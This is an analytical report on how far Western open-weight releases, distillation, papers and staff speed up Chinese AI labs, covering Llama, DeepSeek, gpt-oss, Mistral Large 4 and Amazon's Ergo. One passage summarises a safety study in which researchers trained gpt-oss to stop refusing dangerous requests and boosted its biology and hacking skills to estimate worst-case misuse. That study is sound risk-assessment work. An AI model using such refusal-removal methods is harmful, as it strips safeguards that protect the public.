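Reinforcement learning fails if the model never finds a correct answer, and it works less well for weaker models. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilling from R1 produced far better results than reinforcement learning alone. Losing access to stronger models to distill from could therefore set back a second-tier lab much more than DeepSeek.

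A lab can also use American models for reinforcement learning without copying their answers. The models can grade attempts at tasks that a program can't check, such as writing a report. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude for this. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks it extremely unlikely that those grades went straight into a live training run, because the access was so scattered. But a lab could collect the grades first and use them to train its own grader.

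Reinforcement learning is usually held back by the difficulty of building varied training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises) and checkers that the model can't trick, rather than by a lack of good starting answers. If so, the American environments on tilmanr and Schaeffer's list may matter more to Chinese labs than American answers do, and stopping distillation wouldn't affect those environments.

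The argument shows that leading Chinese labs could carry on without American teacher models, but they might still lose time. The sceptics don't estimate the delay in months, but the effective-compute formula gives a rough range. If distillation makes a lab's training 1.1 times as efficient, losing it delays the lab by half a month at the growth rate used earlier (g = 8.7). If it makes training three times as efficient, which is one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold", the delay is six months. Six months is close to the maximum, because distillation helps less as the student model approaches the teacher's level. For a leading lab, the evidence from reinforcement learning suggests a delay in the lower half of the range.

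### What this means for an open release

Both sides of this dispute imply that an American open release adds little as a teacher as long as Chinese labs can still learn from closed models. If distillation is powerful, those labs already have stronger teachers than the released model, and if it is weak, they can't gain much from the released model either. A released model could still provide a few things that hosted models don't, such as its full reasoning and token probabilities.

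The release is valuable as a model to distill from only if distillation is powerful and American companies stop rival labs from distilling their closed models. Lambert thinks stopping this completely is close to impossible while companies sell access to their best models. They could keep the strongest ones for themselves or for selected customers, which Epoch AI lists among the limits on distillation. Even then, rival labs could learn from Chinese open models, so the American release would help only if it were better than those.

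This reasoning applies only to teaching. A hosted model doesn't give a lab weights to prune or train further, so for those uses the best alternative to the release is another open model or the lab's own pretraining run.

### Papers, staff and theft

A rival can also learn methods without getting a model. Epoch AI asks whether labs can keep up this way when their competitors have ten times as much computation. That gap is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

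Labs can learn new methods quickly from published research and rumour. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training computation. Epoch AI repeats an unconfirmed account that Anthropic built one in about two weeks. A Chinese lab that learned a method just as quickly would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. Larger labs can also copy from smaller ones, especially when the smaller ones publish, so Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap. It also doubts that original ideas would, because testing them takes chips, although it cites two of DeepSeek's inventions as excellent research.

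Other analysts give Chinese labs more credit for ingenuity. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum told Osmonbekov that the labs, short of chips, had found ways to cut the computation needed for attention by a factor of ten. Attention is only part of a model's computation, so the saving on a whole training run would be smaller.

Experienced staff know things that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. To a lab building a new model, a researcher from a leading lab may be more useful than a set of weights. But Chinese labs are at a disadvantage in hiring these researchers. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring is therefore a slow way for a Chinese lab to gain this knowledge, though one well-placed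 recruit could still save it months on a particular problem.

Theft is the hardest to allow for, because a successful theft may never be discovered. A state that had stolen the weights of a leading closed model would gain almost nothing from a weaker open one. An analyst can account for this by estimating the probability that the rival's labs already have stolen weights at least as good as the released ones. If that probability is 10 per cent, the expected time saved falls by 10 per cent. The estimate should cover only the labs that would use the weights, since an intelligence service might steal a model and not pass it on.

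These sources replace different parts of a release, so each part needs its own allowance. In the earlier example of an American model released with its code and a technical report, a leading Chinese lab saved up to 2.3 months at g = 8.7: 0.6 from the weights, 1.2 from a training method in the report and up to 0.5 from the code. If an equally useful open model already exists and the lab can adapt published code from another project, the weights and the code save nothing. If there is also an even chance that the lab would have learned the method from a paper or a new recruit before its training run began, the method saves 0.6 months on average. The total then falls from up to 2.3 months to about 0.6.

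Some estimates, such as Cottier's figure for GPT-3's training settings, already include this allowance. Discounting that figure again because other models' settings were available would understate the release's usefulness.

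## Would Chinese labs have got there without Western open releases?

Chinese labs' main alternative to Llama was the models they could build themselves. They had been publishing work on very large language models for almost two years before Meta released the first Llama.

### Before Llama

Eleven months after OpenAI described GPT-3, *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren et al., 2021) reported a Chinese model with 200 billion weights. The team trained it on 2,048 Huawei Ascend chips, using Huawei's software and 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text. They could not start from GPT-3, because OpenAI offered only limited access to it and had trained it mainly on English.

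*Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2021) describes a model with 245 billion weights from the server maker Inspur, trained on 180 billion tokens with 2,128 chips. By the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight per token, that took about 2.7 × 10²³ operations, or 85 per cent of the 3.14 × 10²³ listed for GPT-3 in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, December 2021) describes a model from Baidu with 260 billion weights.

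Size was a poor guide to quality. The next year, GLM-130B beat Baidu's model by 24 per cent on a set of seven Chinese tests with half as many weights, according to Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) in *GLM-130B*. A team from Tsinghua University and Zhipu trained it between May and July 2022 on 768 A100 chips. Training took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, almost exactly as many as GPT-3's. GLM-130B scored 0.9 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad exam in English, and did better on many other English tests. The team published the weights, code and training logs in August 2022.

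The GLM-130B researchers went through more than 30 failed trials at full scale and spent months finding out why training kept becoming unstable. They also relied on Western research, taking their English text from the Pile, a public dataset from EleutherAI, getting part of their training software from Microsoft, and copying the width of GPT-3's layers. GLM-130B therefore shows that a Chinese lab could match GPT-3 without a Western model's weights, but not that it could have done so without Western papers, data and software. These resources would still have been available if Meta had kept Llama's weights private.

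### What changed after Llama

*LLaMA* (2023) reports that Meta's 13-billion-weight model outperformed GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the weights. Meta achieved this by training small models on far more text, and Chinese labs soon did the same.

| Date | Model | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Operations (× 10²³) | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
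| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | 246 | 180 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | 130 | 400 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| February 2023 | Llama 65B | 65 | 1,400 | 5.5 | 22 |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 70B | 70 | 2,000 | 8.4 | 29 |
| September 2023 | Baichuan 2-13B | 13 | 2,600 | 2.0 | 200 |
| September 2023 | Qwen-14B | 14 | 3,000 | 2.5 | 214 |
| November 2023 | DeepSeek 7B | 7 | 2,000 | 0.8 | 286 |

Llama's influence probably explains some of the jump in the last column after February 2023. The smallest Llama was already trained on about 150 tokens per weight. But DeepMind had published the case for smaller models and more text in 2022, without releasing any weights. The GLM team cited that research and tried to process as many tokens as it could in its 60 days on the cluster. Small models also need less hardware to run, which mattered to companies with few chips. Chinese labs would probably have moved toward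 smaller models trained on more text anyway, though perhaps some months later.

The first Llama's licence gave companies another reason to train their own models. *From Words to Watts* (2023) notes that Meta released the weights for non-commercial use only, so a company could freely copy the published design but not legally sell a product built on the weights. Llama 2, released on 18 July 2023, allowed most commercial uses.

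### What the Chinese developers took

Baichuan, a startup founded in April 2023, published its second generation of models that September. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company trained these models from scratch. The smaller model matches the 7-billion-weight Llama in number of layers, width and number of hidden units. The larger one uses a different method from Llama's to track the positions of tokens. Baichuan assembled its own training text, made its own vocabulary of 125,696 tokens and wrote its own training framework.

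It also ran its own experiments to predict how well the full models would turn out. The team trained a series of small models, with between 10 million and 3 billion weights, on up to a trillion tokens each. It then fitted the curve

L = a × Cᵇ + L∞,

where L is the model's error in predicting text, C the number of training operations, and L∞ the error that would remain however long the training ran. The curve predicted the final error of both full models accurately. If Llama had supplied a complete recipe, Baichuan could have skipped much of this work.

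Reusing weights would have saved Baichuan little computing time. Its 1,024 A800 chips, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, each performed about 180 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the 13-billion-weight model took about 13 days to train. Replacing nine-tenths of that run with Llama 2's weights would have saved 11 or 12 days, or somewhat more if other jobs were using some of the chips.

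Yang and colleagues credit Llama and other open models with having "accelerated research and advances in the field". Their examples are Alpaca and Vicuna, two American models made by fine-tuning Llama. They also name OPT, BLOOM, MPT and Falcon as models that researchers could study freely, so researchers had alternatives to Llama.

Alibaba acknowledged borrowing more directly from Llama. In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) write that they adopted Llama's approach to training and then modified it. They added bias terms, which are small learned offsets, to part of the attention mechanism. They extended the vocabulary OpenAI had published for GPT-4 to about 152,000 tokens and collected up to 3 trillion tokens of their own training text. To handle longer documents, they used a technique that a pseudonymous developer, bloc97, had worked out on Llama models. Alibaba thus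 benefited from outsiders' experiments with Llama in a way that comparing the models' weights would not reveal.

Alibaba kept Llama's basic design in its Qwen models for years. *The novelty exposed* (2026) compares the code for many open models in a widely used software library. In that code, Qwen2 differs from Llama mainly by its bias terms. For Qwen3, the main change took two new lines and two altered ones. These small code differences don't show whether Alibaba's data or training were also similar.

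DeepSeek's first general models, released in November 2023 with 7 and 67 billion weights, also followed Llama's layer design closely. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) report in *DeepSeekMoE* that DeepSeek trained the smaller one on 2 trillion tokens from a collection it had built itself. 01.AI's Yi-34B, released the same month, combined Llama's design with new weights too.

The test results suggest that, by autumn 2023, Chinese labs did better by training their own models than by adapting Llama. In the table, C-Eval is the Chinese exam and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The figures for Chinese-Alpaca and Baichuan 1 come from Yang and colleagues, and the rest come from Bai and colleagues.

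| Model | MMLU | C-Eval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-13B, adapted from Llama | 43.9 | 38.8 | 12.0 |
| Baichuan 1-13B | 51.6 | 52.4 | 26.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.0 | 41.4 | 29.6 |
| Baichuan 2-13B | 59.5 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Llama 65B | 63.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 66.3 | 72.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.8 | 50.1 | 63.3 |

Qwen-14B came close to Llama 2 70B in English and mathematics with a fifth of the weights and 30 per cent of the training computation. These results come from developers' own tests, and Alibaba had included worked instructions in its pretraining text, which tends to raise scores. Still, the gap between the adapted Llama and Baichuan 2 is too large for small differences in testing to explain. Some of the gap reflects resources, since Cui and colleagues adapted Llama with a few dozen chips and Baichuan had over a thousand.

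### DeepSeek's departure from Llama's design

DeepSeek moved away from Llama's design within a few months. Its new models used a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many groups of weights, called experts. Google researchers had built such models years before. In January 2024, Dai and colleagues changed the method by splitting each expert into several smaller ones and keeping a few experts always active to hold knowledge needed for every token.

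Smaller experts allow far more combinations. If a layer has 16 experts and uses two for each token, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and using eight of the 64 gives more than 4.4 billion combinations for the same amount of computation. A 16-billion-weight model with this design performed about as well as DeepSeek's own 7-billion-weight model and Llama 2 7B while using about 40 per cent of the computation.

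DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, introduced a second new design, called latent attention. As a model writes, it normally stores two long lists of numbers, keys and values, for each earlier token. V2 stores one much shorter list:

c = W₁h, from which k = W₂c and v = W₃c,

where h is the model's representation of a token, and k and v are the keys and values it needs later. The matrix W₁ compresses h, and W₂ and W₃ expand the result. V2 also stores a small extra key that records the token's position. This saves a great deal of memory when a model handles long texts or many users.

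Both designs came out before Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so DeepSeek did not get them from that model. Llama 3.1 also contained nothing similar. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a standard design that uses all its weights on every token and differs little from Llama 2's. Meta attributed the improvement mainly to better data and more computation. DeepSeek later took one idea from Meta, training a model to predict several tokens ahead, but it came from a research paper by Gloeckle and colleagues, not from Llama's weights.

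### How much computation V3 took

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, combined the two designs on a much larger scale. It has 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training text as 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the weights in use, as *UberWeb* (2026) also does for such models, gives

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

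Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth that many and reported that it outperformed every other open model. Pretraining took about 54 days on 2,048 H800s, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. At the same speed, the cluster would have needed about 21 months to match Meta's total.

The mixture of experts explains only part of the 11.6-fold saving in computation. In tests by Dai and colleagues, it cut the computation needed for a given quality by a factor of 2.5 to 5.5, depending on the model. That leaves a factor of two to five for better data, other methods and five months of general progress. DeepSeek could have learned something about data from Meta's long report on Llama 3, published several months before V3, but Meta could have published that report without releasing the weights.

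The widely quoted $5.6 million cost of V3 is a poor measure of DeepSeek's independence. It covers the final training run at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and DeepSeek says it leaves out earlier research and experiments. A lab without that research could not have built V3 for $5.6 million, even with Llama.

### What R1-Zero shows

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3's base model without worked examples of reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers and a program checked them. The training strengthened answers that scored above their group's average and weakened the others. The size of each adjustment depended on the answer's difference from the average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers were right, for example, each right answer counted for about +1.7 and each wrong one for about −0.6. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6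 to 77.9 per cent.

R1 did start from several thousand worked examples. DeepSeek generated them with R1-Zero, had people rewrite some to be more readable, and used V3 to tidy the reasoning. None of this required reasoning text from an American model. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers, so DeepSeek could not have copied it just by buying access.

American models may still have helped DeepSeek, despite the evidence from R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* discloses that V3's training text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek says that it did not add such text deliberately, but American agencies allege that the company also extracted answers on purpose. OpenAI's o1 had also shown that long reasoning worked, four months before R1 appeared. All of this help would have come from closed models, so it would have been available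 even if Meta had never published Llama.

DeepSeek also used Western open-source software. It generated R1-Zero's attempts with vLLM, a serving engine that began as a project at Berkeley. Losing all Western open source would have slowed DeepSeek far more than losing only Llama's weights.

### Was Llama decisive, helpful or replaceable?

Marcus, MERICS and the New York Times all lean towards the view that Llama was decisive, though the newspaper relied on a misreading of the dispute over Yi-34B. The best evidence for this view is that Alibaba said it had adopted Llama's approach, and that Baichuan, 01.AI and DeepSeek all used Llama's basic design within ten months of its release. The first Llama's developers wrote that they hoped its release might speed up the development of language models.

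The same labs' records also count against this view. They trained their own weights, and the design they borrowed consisted mostly of ideas other researchers had already published. Marcus cited reports that DeepSeek began by retraining Llama, but Dai and colleagues describe an early model trained on DeepSeek's own collection of text. DeepSeek did retrain two Llama models in January 2025 to demonstrate distillation from R1, which may have caused some confusion. The American government's claim about distillation mainly concerns closed models, so it does not support this view either.

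Meinhardt and colleagues think Llama mattered mainly at the start. As examples of early work that built on it, they link to the Chinese Llama project by Cui and colleagues and to an article about Yi. Cui's small research team reused Llama's weights, while the well-funded startup behind Yi reused its design. These examples can't show how many labs depended on Llama or how much time each saved, but the pattern fits the technical reports from 2023 and 2024.

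Other writers explain China's progress with little or no reference to Llama. In *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, Kevin Xu points to industrial data, close ties between companies and universities, and talent, noting that 47 per cent of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, credit American chip restrictions, which they say forced Chinese labs to improve their designs because they could not use more hardware. DeepSeek's low training costs fit that explanation, but it can't be the full one, since Google had developed mixtures of experts with plenty of chips. Neither commentary tries to work out what would have happened without Llama.

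The dates are stronger evidence that Llama was replaceable. GLM-130B matched GPT-3 before the first Llama was released, and by June 2023 InternLM scored far higher than adapted Llama models on C-Eval. The argument is weaker when the replacement is another Western model, because Falcon or MPT could have replaced Llama if only Meta had withheld its weights, but not if every Western developer had.

The leading Chinese labs would very probably have reached their 2024 and 2025 results without Western open weights, though somewhat later. Llama helped weaker labs more, mostly in 2023. By V2 at the latest, DeepSeek was working on designs that no Llama model contained.

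### An estimate for Llama 2

The following estimate was calculated for this report. It compares what happened with a world in which Meta described Llama 2 in a paper on 18 July 2023 but kept the weights private. Everything else stays the same, so the first Llama and other open models are still available. The ranges are judgements, not statistical intervals.

The first case is a new lab that has 1,024 A800 chips, as Baichuan did, but no base model of its own. It wants a model that works in Chinese and is about as good as Llama 2 70B in English and mathematics. Without Llama 2, it could get one in two ways.

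- It could train the model itself. Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, or 53 days on those chips. Writing the training code and preparing the data might take another two to three months, if the lab resembled EleutherAI in Cottier's study. The total is roughly four to five months. Adapting Llama 2 might have taken one month, so having the weights would save three to four.
- It could wait for another open model. Qwen-14B, which was nearly as good, came out just over two months after Llama 2. Yi-34B, which ranked higher on a leading English leaderboard, followed after 3.6 months. The lab would have to adapt any of these models, so the adaptation time cancels out and Llama 2 saves only the wait.

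Llama 2 saved the lab about two months if Qwen-14B was good enough, and three to four months if the lab needed a stronger model. If knowledge of Chinese mattered most, Llama 2 saved no time, because Baichuan 1-13B had come out a week earlier and scored slightly higher on C-Eval than even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The estimated saving is therefore zero to four months, with a best guess of two.

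A smaller cluster would not raise the upper limit much. With 256 chips, training alone would take seven months, but the lab could still download Yi-34B in November.

Training a model of about V3's size takes about four times as much computation as training Llama 2 70B. Even if the leading Chinese lab at the time could have reused all the computation that went into Llama 2's weights, it would have skipped only a quarter of a 54-day run, or about two weeks. But Alibaba, Baichuan and DeepSeek trained their own models, and Llama 2's weights would not fit a network with DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts layers and latent attention. Reusing the weights therefore most likely saved no time.

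The lab may still have learned from what other people did with Llama 2, as Alibaba did from bloc97's work on Llama models. No source measures that benefit. Allowing zero to two weeks for it gives a total of zero to one month, with a best guess of one week. Training on Llama 2's answers would have added nothing, because GPT-4 was stronger and Chinese researchers were already training on GPT-4's answers.

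| | New lab | Leading Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A bilingual model about as good as Llama 2 70B | A new flagship of about V3's size |
| Main alternative to Llama 2 | Qwen-14B or Yi-34B | Its own pretraining |
| Range | 0–4 months | 0–1 month |
| Best guess | 2 months | 1 week |

For China's best models, the leading lab's figure is the one that counts.

The least certain assumption in the estimate for the new lab is that Alibaba and 01.AI would have released Qwen-14B and Yi-34B on the same dates without Llama 2. Alibaba released Qwen-14B ten weeks after Llama 2, so it had probably gathered most of its data before Llama 2 came out, but it may have changed its plans in response. If Llama 2 brought both models forward by a month, the best guess for the new lab rises from two months to three. A project calendar from either company, written before Llama 2's release on 18 July 2023 and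 revised afterwards, would be better evidence of this than any benchmark.

Comparing model weights could change the answer for the leading lab. Baichuan 2-7B has the same dimensions as Llama 2 7B, so the statistical test by Zhu and colleagues could show whether they share an origin. A match would contradict Baichuan's claim to have trained from scratch and raise doubts about similar claims by other labs. The estimate would rise above one month if internal records showed that Alibaba or DeepSeek had used Llama 2 to choose settings and had cancelled months of experiments as a result. It would fall towards zero if records showed that those labs had fixed their designs and data before July 2023.

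## Releases made after Chinese open models took the lead

Llama 2 saved a new Chinese lab an estimated two months, because the lab would otherwise have waited about that long for a comparable Chinese model. A Chinese lab that downloads an American open model today can usually download a better Chinese one instead, so a similar release may now save it no time.

### How the saving falls to zero

The time a release saves a rival is A = max(0, T − ℓ), where T is how long the rival would otherwise wait for a substitute and ℓ is how long it needs to put the released weights to use. If the rival already has an equal model, T is zero and the release saves it no time.

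A release stops saving a rival time before the rival has fully caught up. A rival that gains 13.8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as Moonshot did before Kimi K3, would take seven months to match a released model eight points ahead of its best. If adopting the weights takes two months, the release saves five months. A four-point lead saves a month and a half, and a lead of less than 2.3 points saves nothing, because the rival would match the released model on its own before it got the weights working.

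How much an open release advances China's best models depends on how it compares with the strongest model in any Chinese lab, published or not. For a second-tier lab, the effect depends on how the release compares with the strongest model the lab can already download. The two comparisons give nearly the same answer as long as the leading Chinese labs publish their best work.

### When the lead changed hands

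Chinese open models can be said to have taken the lead as early as December 2024, when DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed every other open model, including the largest Llama 3.1. DeepSeek released R1 a month later. By August 2025 the change was clear to American developers. OpenAI chose DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking as the leading open models to compare with its own.

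Chinese open models then became more popular. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a count in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. That share is better evidence of how convenient Qwen's models are than of how close they are to the frontier. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Brand agreed that Qwen's small models were excellent, but Lambert thought its largest ones had never ranked as high.

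Moonshot widened the Chinese lead with Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro that autumn. Raschka calculated that, as of 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, trailed K3.1 Pro by almost three months.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI published two open-weight reasoning models on 5 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has 117 billion weights, uses 5.1 billion of them on each token and took 2.1 million chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. That training would take 43 days on 2,048 H100s, about the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3. A lab that had no comparable model and couldn't get one elsewhere could have skipped roughly six weeks of training.

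Before the release, OpenAI studied how much harm people could do by misusing the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They gave it a web browser and specialist questions for biology, and 264 challenges for hacking. They then compared the resulting model with models anyone could already use.

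On the company's four biology tests, the altered model matched Kimi K2 on one and was slightly ahead of R1-0528 on another. It was indistinguishable from all three Chinese models on the third and clearly ahead of them on the fourth. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier.

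Even this small advantage is probably an overestimate, because the researchers gave their own model the extra training and tools but tested the Chinese models largely as they were. They acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with a Chinese model. They also warn that many releases that each add little could together raise open models to a dangerous level.

The study is less informative about rival labs than about criminals or terrorists, because its hypothetical attacker can spend millions of dollars on further training but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had already built the models that OpenAI used for comparison. The hacking tests, however, compared gpt-oss only with OpenAI's closed o3, so they don't show what it added beyond Chinese open models. Wallace and colleagues also left out the ability to improve AI itself, the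 risk category closest to helping a rival lab, because gpt-oss was far from OpenAI's threshold for it.

General test results support the same conclusion. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test on which Kimi K2 had already scored 65.8 per cent. The release of OpenAI's weights therefore probably saved the leading Chinese labs no time. Second-tier labs could already download Kimi K2.

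The model may have been more useful for training other models on its outputs. OpenAI trained it with methods similar to those behind o3, and, unlike o3, it shows all of its reasoning. It scored 95.8 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for the original R1. But DeepSeek had already updated R1 by then, and R1's reasoning was also open.

OpenAI's two documents date from the release, so they can't show whether any Chinese lab went on to use gpt-oss.

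### Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo

*Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip does 2.5 times the work of an H100, a lab with 3,000 H100s would need nearly seven months to repeat the run. The weights are the product of a large amount of computation, which Chinese labs would find hard to supply.

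The release of Mistral Large 4 probably saved Chinese labs no time. When Mistral published the weights in late October 2026, it called Large 4 the best open model for coding, but the model was only slightly ahead of Chinese open models. It scored 19.7 per cent on one private coding test, against 19.3 for a DeepSeek model, and 41 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Two Chinese open models beat it on an index of cybersecurity skills.

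Mistral's comparison also left out Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot already offered as a hosted service. Mistral had planned to publish Large 4's weights on 27 October, and Moonshot had promised to publish K3.1 Pro's by 4 November. Under that schedule, a Chinese lab that needed more than eight days to put Large 4 to use would have been no worse off waiting for K3.1 Pro.

Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. Amazon (2026) compared it with other models on twelve benchmarks, six of which appear below. The first two are Amazon's own tests, built from its internal work and kept out of Ergo's training data. Fable 5.2 is a closed model from Anthropic.

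| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's software engineering) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 44.3 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's very long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 70.2 |
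| FrontierML (machine learning) | 24.5 | 29.6 | 12.7 | 19.6 | 53.5 |

K3.1 Pro beat Large 4 on all twelve benchmarks and beat Ergo on eight. GLM-5.3 also beat Large 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whereas Mistral's result put Large 4 one point ahead, so that lead is weak evidence that Large 4 is better on that benchmark.

Three of Ergo's four wins came on Amazon's own tests. This could mean that Ergo is better than public benchmarks suggest, since Chinese open models tend to do worse on private tests, or that Amazon built it for the kind of work Amazon does. Paul (2026), in *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model*, credits Ergo with the best open-weight score on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, but five open models score higher in Amazon's own table.

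On this evidence, Ergo saves the leading Chinese labs no time overall, with a possible exception in software engineering.

### The same reasoning in American export rules

The American government once built this reasoning into its export controls. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not to export open weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the explanation given by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, that the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

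Another clause exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one. This makes sense because a rival gains little from stealing a model when it can download a better one. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that this threshold would rise as developers published stronger models. The exemption applied even to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which controls began, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

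The rule's weakness was its measure of power. It counted only the operations used to train a model, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). By that measure, the largest Llama 3.1 was more than eleven times as powerful as DeepSeek-V3, although V3 performed better.

The exemption could lift controls on a model only after someone had published a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K3 was probably trained with less than a third of that, so its release would not have lifted any controls. A closed American model trained with 10²⁶ operations would have stayed controlled even if K3 outperformed it. In January 2025, BIS believed that no existing model met the conditions for control. *The Open Weight Paradox* calls the rule largely symbolic, which is fair for the models of that time. Comparing capabilities instead of training operations would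 have matched the rule's purpose better, but officials would have had to choose the tests.

### American models that learned from Chinese ones

American developers now use Chinese releases much as Chinese developers used Llama. The best-documented case is Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights from Thinking Machines Lab. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company trained Inkling from scratch but used data from other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase. Weijin Research's *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that Inkling uses DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design.

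Thinking Machines Lab's general disclosure, *Training Data Documentation*, is less specific and says only that the company uses synthetic data. Moonshot had invited such use of its model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) says the company published the weights so that researchers and developers could "explore, refine, and deploy" the model's abilities.

Kimi K2.5 probably saved Thinking Machines little time. Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes* reports that the company pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens. With 41 billion weights in use, that takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and Kimi replaced none of that computation. Thinking Machines used Kimi's answers for the first fine-tuning, but most of the post-training computation went into the reinforcement learning that followed, which included more than 30 million attempts at tasks. The company also used other open models as teachers, so it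 could probably have managed without Kimi. But it was new and had no earlier model of its own to write the first examples, so open teachers as a group may have saved it weeks.

Sequoia notes that this route was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid companies from training competing models on their outputs. Sequoia is an investor that wants American labs to sell the right to do this, so it has reason to stress American dependence on China, but the two labs do have these terms.

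Other American companies sell or support Chinese models. Microsoft offers Kimi K2.5 to its cloud customers through its catalogue (*FW Kimi K2.5*), and NVIDIA publishes instructions for fine-tuning it. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models. These examples don't show that Chinese releases have sped up the best American labs, because they only involve using the models.

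This exchange makes some American releases less valuable to China. For example, some of what a Chinese lab would gain by training on Inkling's answers originally came from Moonshot's model.

### What a weaker release can still supply

A release that is weaker overall may still be the best at one skill. Ergo's seven-point lead over K3.1 Pro on Amazon's software engineering test could make it a useful teacher for that kind of work. But such leads can disappear quickly. Mistral raised Large 4 from 28 to 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with three weeks of extra reinforcement learning. If a Chinese lab could improve as fast on the tasks in Amazon's test, it would close the gap in less time than it would need to set up Ergo as a teacher.

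A release can also reveal a better method, though the weights alone would reveal only part of it. Amazon's efficiency estimates for Ergo are no evidence that it knows a method Chinese labs don't. According to Paul, Amazon estimates that Ergo's base model is 19.6 times as efficient as Kimi K2's on code and 5.9 times as efficient on documents. But Kimi K2 came out nearly 17 months before Ergo. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, the field as a whole would have become about 25 times as efficient in that time. Moonshot has also improved its own methods since K2.

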